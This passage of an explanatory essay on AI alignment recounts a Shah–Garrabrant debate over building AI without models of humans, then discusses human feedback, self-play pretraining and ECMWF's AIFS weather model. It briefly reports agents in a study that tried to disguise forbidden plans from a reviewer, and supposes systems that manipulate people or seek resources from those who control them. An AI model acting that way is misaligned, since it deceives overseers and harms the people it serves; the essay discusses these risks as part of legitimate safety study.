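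Shah's other objection concerns oversight. In amplification and debate, people can examine how a system reached its answer as well as the answer. If the system's training depends on their verdicts, it will learn about those people. Builders could avoid that by rewarding only results, but then the system might reach good results through reasoning that nobody has examined or would endorse.

Garrabrant agreed that this was a real danger, but argued that human models also make oversight harder. Garrabrant thought that with 20 years of effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people is trying to help them or manipulate them. A ban on human models would therefore be a rule that overseers could check. By 2021, this argument had replaced the independent audit as Garrabrant's main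 reason for wanting systems without human models.

Shah at first thought that a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people, whoever judges its work. Later in the conversation, Shah accepted that it also matters whether people judge the system's reasoning. Doing so might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten, a number Shah admitted to making up. It might add only 1 percent for a marketing system, which needs to understand people anyway. So a split keeps the most information about people out of the machine when the delegated parts resemble physics and people judge only the results, but people then give up the most oversight.

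Shah also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people. One far more capable than people might want more resources and quickly learn about the people who controlled those resources. Garrabrant replied that the approach was only meant to be temporary. Neither could say which approach was riskier in general, and much of their disagreement was over how well people will be able to oversee an AI system's reasoning. But both favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

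### What present systems learn from

Garrabrant suggested that without safety researchers, developers might simply have built systems to solve problems. Shah thought they would have used human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward. Developers now use human feedback widely, as Shah predicted.

Language models learn about people even before that stage, because developers first train them to imitate human language, reasoning and behaviour, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains. A model that writes a proof for Lean still has what it learned from that training. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on tasks with automatic scores, yet some of them tried to disguise forbidden plans from a reviewer. A model's knowledge of people hardly matters for the proof itself, because persuasion has no effect on Lean's check, but it does matter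 when people read the model's account of why the theorem is important.

Training on formal data comes closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) describes two models that start from random settings and train without human text. One writes small programs, and the other learns to predict their output. Researchers chose to reward the first model for programs that are neither too easy nor too hard for the second. The method is an early proof of concept, but with more computing, the second model got steadily better at predicting real-world data it had never trained on. Investors are interested in related ideas. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a startup valued at $5 billion hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI.

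*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses every day. The model learned to predict conditions six hours ahead using physical data, in the form of reconstructions of the world's weather since 1979. Its training penalised the squared difference between the forecast and the recorded weather, so it couldn't get a better score by pleasing a forecaster.

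The centre's staff set that target. They chose what to predict partly for its usefulness, adding sunlight and wind speed 100 metres above the ground for the energy industry, and soil moisture for drought forecasts. They also decided how much errors in each variable should count, giving less weight to soil moisture and vertical air movement because the data on them were less reliable.

The staff also revise the model from outside. An earlier version predicted too much drizzle and sometimes negative rainfall, so they made negative values impossible, which improved rain forecasts by up to 12 percent. AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* (2026) gives 12 May as the launch date of the next version. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that this version represents the rising and sinking of tropical air more realistically.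 This improvement did not directly raise the forecast scores, so the staff had to look for it separately. Their idea of a realistic atmosphere can therefore influence the model, but later measurements can show if that idea is wrong.

The performance loss Shah describes seems small here, because nobody's preferences affect whether it rains. A transit agency could use such a model to predict which lines will flood, but the model contains no information about who needs to travel on them.
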